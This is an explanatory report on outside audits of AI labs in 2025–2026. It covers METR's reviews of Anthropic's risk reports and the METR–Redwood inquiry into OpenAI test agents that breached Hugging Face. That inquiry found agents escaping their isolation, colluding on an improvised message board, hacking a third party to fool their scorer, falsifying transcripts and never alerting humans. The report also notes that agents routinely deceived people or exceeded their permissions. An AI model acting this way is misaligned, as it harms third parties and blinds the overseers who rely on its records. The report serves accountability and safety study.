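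METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks from the first draft to publication. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, sample data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. It also let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

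METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It then sought to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By publication, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistency. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

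Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to write reasoning people approve of may stop revealing what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outside test of the finished model would probably not have uncovered the error.

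METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory have acted on bad motives without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might have missed this. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not affected its results. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, though METR also added some new ones. METR judged the redactions reasonable, and Anthropic followed its suggestion to describe more of the redacted material on differences between its models.

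METR still had to trust Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4, because it could not verify them directly. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes. In its response, Anthropic largely agreed with METR and its own internal critics, though it did not endorse every concern. It said more time could have resolved some disagreements, but it preferred to publish.

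In February 2026, Anthropic began requiring a risk report every three to six months under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The commentator Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promised only to "work towards" a practice of comprehensive, public outside review. The new version also dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It could therefore describe a serious danger candidly, have an outside reviewer confirm the description, and still continue development.

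Anthropic's first regular report, published in February, covers a range of dangers. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, it describes how people could misuse the models, what the models can currently do, and what the company does to reduce the risk. It then gives an overall judgement.

Anthropic published a separate report that month on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR said it received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's conduct were sensitive enough. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and METR knew of some minor misconduct they had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

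METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are useful evidence, but they were available only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished. Anthropic gave METR a revised version of the report on 3 March, and METR expected similar changes to the public version.

METR (2026) made its sharpest criticism in May, in a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models taking over research and development. Anthropic had argued that this posed a very low risk of catastrophe, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research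 considerably before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. But it accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR recommended a bigger survey with more detailed answers, and other measures that would give earlier warning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took Anthropic's planned revisions into account and no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence.

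In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but it had more reservations about the evidence each time. The reports covered different subjects, so this does not prove that Anthropic's standards fell. It may be harder to argue convincingly that a more capable model is safe. The reviews led to corrections, but there is no sign that any of them changed a decision about releasing a model.

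SecureBio has piloted a review of an Anthropic risk report in its own field. SecureBio describes an arrangement in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final checkpoint to examine for other dangers, but it disclosed no such assessment of chemical and biological risks. Its own judgement on chemical and biological weapons relied heavily on a few human experts, so a second opinion would have been valuable.

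Anthropic's next general risk report, dated 14 August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The best-known such incident was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". It also had an instance of its Mythos 5 model review the report. The reviewer was not independent, though it had unusually wide access to internal messages, documents and code. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review but, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk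 Report*, had not done so.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot in which it assessed risks at several companies itself in a single exercise, instead of reviewing a company's own assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

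METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could publish, and then wrote the public report.

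METR measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided it was easy to check whether the work was succeeding. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR also looked at whether the agents might be inclined to do harm. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misconduct and relied more on real incidents, including some the companies had reported to it privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

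METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. It has since listed a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

The contracts were better than in most earlier work, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out if it left before approving confidential material for the report, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR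 mentioned this only when it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR openly acknowledged the pressure to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to the main findings, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The report is therefore more useful as a warning about the industry than as a guide to which developer is most careful. The companies announced no specific safety changes in response, but OpenAI updated its answers to the pilot's questionnaire for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

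### What prompted these arrangements

Insider criticism does not explain well why pre-release testing began. METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude came more than a year before the resignations at OpenAI, and "Right to Warn" did not ask for outside tests of models. Evaluators did much to create the practice. METR says it tests models partly to understand what they can do and partly to try out ways for outside evaluators to work.

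Researchers inside the companies also helped, usually by cooperating with outsiders rather than by criticizing their employers in public. Anthropic's alignment team saw the exchange with OpenAI as a way to improve a young science and find blind spots. An Anthropic employee started a separate collaboration in which a METR researcher tested the company's systems from the inside, and METR used some of the results in the Frontier Risk Report.

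Anthropic described its 2025 pilot as practice for duties it might later take on under its own policy. It then adopted regular risk reports in the same policy in which it abandoned its promise to pause. Competition is a fairly good explanation for abandoning the promise, since Anthropic made its willingness to stop depend on its lead over rivals. Anthropic may have meant the reports partly to make up for the abandoned promise, but it had started working on them months earlier.

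The August report is the clearest example of events forcing a company to reconsider. In it, Anthropic raised its published risk level, without an outside review, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

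## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

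On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. Their inquiry is the main public example of an external audit after an incident, and it was much narrower than the kind of investigation METR had just proposed.

### METR's proposed method

METR published its proposal on 28 July. It relies on transcripts, staff interviews and a study of the training. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances.

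In the other half of the plan, investigators would look for the root cause by trying to trace the misconduct to particular training runs, and would judge whether the developer's remedies would work. Fixing a security hole closes only one route, and if training has rewarded a model for breaking out of its test environment, the model may try another. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

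OpenAI agreed to a narrow inquiry with seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed and covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misconduct. The inquiry did not cover training, safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded misconduct in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

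METR is also investigating incidents involving Anthropic's models. It had published no findings by early October 2026, so it is too early to say whether METR will examine the models' training.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the OpenAI investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access in unusual detail. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises.

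Much of the evidence came from a message board that the agents had improvised inside software OpenAI used to supply them with program files.

| Visit | Records OpenAI provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then 200 more; 150,000 message-board entries, then the full 1.2 million | Too little time and too many doubts about the data for confident conclusions |
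| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time to study them | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, making about 1,300 in all | Most of the activity covered; proof that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. After the second visit, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It then collected a much larger set of transcripts using a simple search for agents that had used the board. With that set, the investigators identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

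OpenAI originally chose to proceed with the smaller set of records because gathering everything would take longer. The investigators agreed, provided they could say in their report what was missing. If they had stopped there, they would have missed the falsified transcripts, which they discovered only on the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, but the episode shows how misleading a company's first selection of records can be, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

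The investigators could read the agents' raw chains of thought, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for further data. They also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

Under METR's usual terms, OpenAI paid no fee but gave free use of its models, worth about \$400,000 by Wijk and colleagues' estimate. OpenAI also switched off safeguards that had been blocking their work and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read) per minute.

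OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

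OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted that their editing was also influenced by the possibility that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions, but the report's facts are probably more reliable than its choice of what to stress.

### What the agents did and why

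About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model powered roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The investigators found a stranger motive than the early public explanation, which was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness that ExploitGym told them to use could not get them into the target program. Within hours, however, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without breaking into anything.

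The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would also check how they had obtained these answers. So instead of simply submitting them, the agents spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts, so most agents had both motives. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

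OpenAI's version of the test graded only the answer and did not include the check the agents anticipated, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

The agents were trying to defeat the system that scored them. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified entries. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small experiment, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. But investigators and safety staff rely on the same kind of record to find out what an agent has done.

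The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, yet this rarely stopped them. Some ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Searches of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The two reports agree on the main points: the internal research model drove the attack, the message board allowed the agents to cooperate, and impossible tasks encouraged them to cheat. On the last point, OpenAI reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

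The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report treats the attack as an attempt to cheat by obtaining solutions online. A shorter OpenAI post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to the outside investigators' view. It says many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. The investigators made this the centre of their explanation and tried to measure how common it was.

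The two accounts of the falsified transcripts are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The METR and Redwood investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different set of logs, but neither report makes clear whether they do. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not have raised the discrepancy.

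OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its conduct. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using another such board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the software they were using as a message board, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the software and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings, which the outside investigators had no mandate to examine.

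OpenAI also published evidence that agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them during one training run that contributed to the internal model, and it found cases in which the training had rewarded them for it. Under METR's proposal, outsiders would investigate root causes of this kind. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for the lawyers OpenAI had engaged over the incident, so its checks were less independent than METR's.

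METR was reassured in June that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct, but these disclosures also weaken that reassurance. The agents in July were also open about what they were doing, in reasoning that OpenAI could read, but OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It linked its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

### What the investigators could not establish

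The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The model made mistakes, once overlooking a large amount of data, and it tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

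GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They thought capable human researchers would have done better with enough time but could not have covered as much material in six days.

The investigators also could not rule out more skilful tampering, since a successful forgery might leave no trace. By 19 July, the agents had gained enough control over OpenAI's systems to edit the message board, and OpenAI copied it for the investigators a day later. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered it significantly. For the days before 6 July, the investigators saw only one transcript and relied on OpenAI's attestation that they were not missing any critical steps.

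The investigators also could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. An outside process had probably shut them down, so it is unclear whether the attack faded because the agents had abandoned it or because OpenAI's own systems happened to cut it short. The inquiry did not cover whether these agents would have done something more harmful or had attacked others for unrelated reasons.

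### Which changes followed from the findings

OpenAI made extensive changes after the breach, but it has not said publicly that any particular safety measure resulted from the outside findings. It wrote only that the METR and Redwood assessment had "informed its own analysis". The most urgent steps came too early to have resulted from the inquiry. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, shut down the family of internal models by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

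OpenAI's later measures cover monitoring, training and the handling of alerts. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It also moved staff to safety and security work and paused some training while it strengthened its defences.

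Some of these measures fit well with the investigators' findings that agents took orders from other agents and pursued impossible tasks for days. But OpenAI had found the same patterns in its own analysis, so it might have made the same changes without the outside investigation. The one clear effect of the outside work was that OpenAI gathered a far more complete set of transcripts after the investigators questioned the first set.

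OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this, and an alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule deals with the June failure more directly than better detection does. An outside check of whether staff follow the rule would be valuable, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies.

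### What prompted OpenAI to admit outsiders

The breach was probably the main reason. Hugging Face had already made it public, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret for long. A commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents attacked another company. The timing supports this. OpenAI discussed the May message boards at the Black Hat security conference in August, a week after the inquiry began, according to a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

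OpenAI also had practical reasons to cooperate. The breach raised questions about its liability, as The Record noted, and an account from respected outsiders would be more credible than its own. OpenAI kept control over the investigation's scope and what non-public information could appear. It disclosed the missed warnings itself, however, so this control does not show that it set the limits to hide its mistakes.

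METR's proposal influenced the inquiry's questions but probably did not persuade OpenAI to hold it. The two reached an agreement only a day after METR published the proposal, which suggests they were already talking. Their earlier work together, including the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, would have made this easier.

There is no good evidence that insider criticism played a part in OpenAI's decision to let the investigators in, and the published accounts contain no mention of employees pressing for it. OpenAI's researchers helped the inquiry by answering questions and collecting data, and Wijk and colleagues thanked them for being forthcoming.

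## Letters, resignations and dismissals at the labs in 2026

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports this exchange in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, based on a letter by members of Congress that cited The New York Times. The breach confirmed the employees' concern, since OpenAI had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests from which its agents escaped. But the newspaper did not publish its story until 29 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, so the warning put no public pressure on OpenAI when it could have helped.

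Other insiders went public during the year. Where they made no explicit demand, the table gives the one their complaint implied.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Complaint | Demand | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two OpenAI employees, internally | Poor monitoring of the newest models in tests | Better monitoring (implied) | Tests had to move fast |
| February | An OpenAI researcher, who resigned | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users | A different approach to advertising (implied) | No direct reply reported |
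| February | An OpenAI safety executive, whom the company dismissed | A planned "adult mode" would harm users | No release as planned (implied) | It dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague |
| 28 July | 1,386 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | AI development is outrunning safety research | A slowdown led by governments | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea in September |
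| Early September | Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic | The race to build self-improving AI could end in disaster | An end to the race (implied) | Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and promised to admit outside evaluators |
| 8 October | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had dismissed | Staff are afraid to speak, and models are becoming harder to monitor | Embedded auditors, models that people can monitor, open dialogue with outsiders | It "strongly" agreed, but stood by the dismissals |
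| October | David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI | OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear | Safety methods from aviation and nuclear engineering | None known |

### The February departures

During one week in February, a researcher left OpenAI after two years because of "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, and explained her decision in The New York Times. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* also mentions an engineer who wrote on X about finally feeling the "existential threat" from AI, apparently referring to job losses.

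The safety executive had warned that adult mode would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, a claim she called "absolutely false". Outsiders had no way to check the company's explanation, and they faced the same problem in October.

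Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that leading researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI that month with warnings about the risks of AI. There is no sign that any of these departures led to a promise of outside checks.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon's resignation

The Hugging Face breach united critics across the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" means slowing work on the most advanced systems so that safety research can catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* traces the word to Jasmine Wang, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

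In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang described the letter as a request for the US government to pace AI development. She counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, which would imply a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Even if her guess is too high, about a hundred times as many people signed this letter as signed "Right to Warn" in 2024. But the letter asked for government action, so no single company could grant the request, and a chief executive could endorse it without committing their company to much.

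The endorsements came in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. METR and Redwood's external audit of the breach had led to his criticism. He called their report "a bit of a ‘holy s—’ moment", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Days later he resigned publicly, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

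Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the risks were too great for the industry to keep up its current pace. He also promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman agreed about the pace and, on 12 September, said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" but also said that labs running unsafe experiments should shut down.

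The July letter had gone more than six weeks without an endorsement from either chief executive. This suggests that the breach, METR's findings and the public alarm after Coxon's departure influenced them more than the signatures alone did. Insiders supplied the word and much of the alarm. But they mainly wanted companies to slow the race to develop AI, and outside evaluators can only observe how a company develops it.

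### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

Robinson was OpenAI's safety transparency lead and had worked there for more than three years. In an October essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI virtually guarantees failures by waiting for problems to emerge before fixing them. His examples were the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

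He was criticising "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems in stages and learning from the results. Altman has long defended the practice on safety grounds, arguing that public use helps a company find and correct flaws early, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted. The argument is reasonable for flaws that show up in ordinary conversations, but it does not apply to the July attack, because most of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

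Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, where designers try to ensure that no single fault or human error can cause a disaster. Those industries were once reactive too, and learned much of what they know from fatal accidents. Robinson answered that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any one meltdown. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace of work inside OpenAI made this nearly impossible.

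### How the three dismissals came about

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak worked on safety, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the breach, and Balesni says he was also involved in investigating it.

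All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, which Wang co-authored, on the safety value of a model's chain of thought. By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were discussing new architectures that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Such a model might be more capable, but its developer would lose one of the best ways to see what it was planning.

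The Hindustan Times reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, later drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and that Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, he says, he shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets.

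During the same weeks, METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

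On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings that began at the same time.

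### What the researchers and OpenAI say

Each of the researchers reports a different explanation from OpenAI.

| Researcher | Reason that OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
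| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni has written that all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt as an employee, declined to comment on the dismissals.

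OpenAI says it found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement on 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company's research leaders cited "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes the explanation Wang reports harder to understand.

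The two sides appear to agree on the basic events but disagree about whether confidential information left the company and whether OpenAI had permitted the conversations. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nolan also points out that nobody has shown that the information was connected to the incidents OpenAI had been criticized for.

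There are good reasons to take OpenAI's account seriously. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man on suspicion of bugging its meetings. Disappearing messages would have made it hard for investigators to establish what anyone had said, although Korbak calls them standard security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while working there, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

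The differing explanations count against OpenAI. In a commentary for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin called the stated reasons weak and thought they were probably pretexts, given that the company had dismissed everyone at the same hour. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach but gave no details, which did little to resolve these doubts. Critics can also point to April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, a charge he too disputed.

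The researchers' outspokenness doesn't prove much either way. The leak concerned designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read, and the employees most worried about those designs were the most likely to discuss them with Greenblatt. A search for the source would probably have led to them whether managers were investigating honestly or wanted an excuse to remove them. The public cannot know which it was until OpenAI describes the alleged violations or an outsider examines the evidence.

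### The open letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as a pretext for withdrawing.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
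- It should support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside experts.

They also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to share the letter with staff. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to a passage quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

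A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In the public statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. It agreed that keeping advanced models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It did not address the request for clear rules on outside contacts in that statement. Zvi observes that OpenAI would have expressed support for these recommendations whether or not it was sincere. The company could show its sincerity by signing contracts and publishing rules.

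Balesni and Korbak gave their first broadcast interview later that month. In Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, they repeated that OpenAI had dismissed them for prioritising safety, and criticised the progress of outside audits. The Wall Street Journal also reported on the leak inquiry, the phone searches and the suspicion of Greenblatt. Korbak told the newspaper that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties.

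### Why evaluators depend on staff

METR relied on employees as well as documents in its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and in the Hugging Face investigation. An employee who knows that records are incomplete may be the only person who can tell the evaluator.

Greenblatt's overlapping roles meant that an employee could easily get into trouble for talking to him. He was an official investigator of the breach, a researcher at an independent nonprofit and a campaigner against the kind of design that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. A message to him about how well people could read a model's reasoning might have been part of the investigation or an unauthorised disclosure. The sender had to judge which it was from the details, so an anxious employee would say as little as possible.

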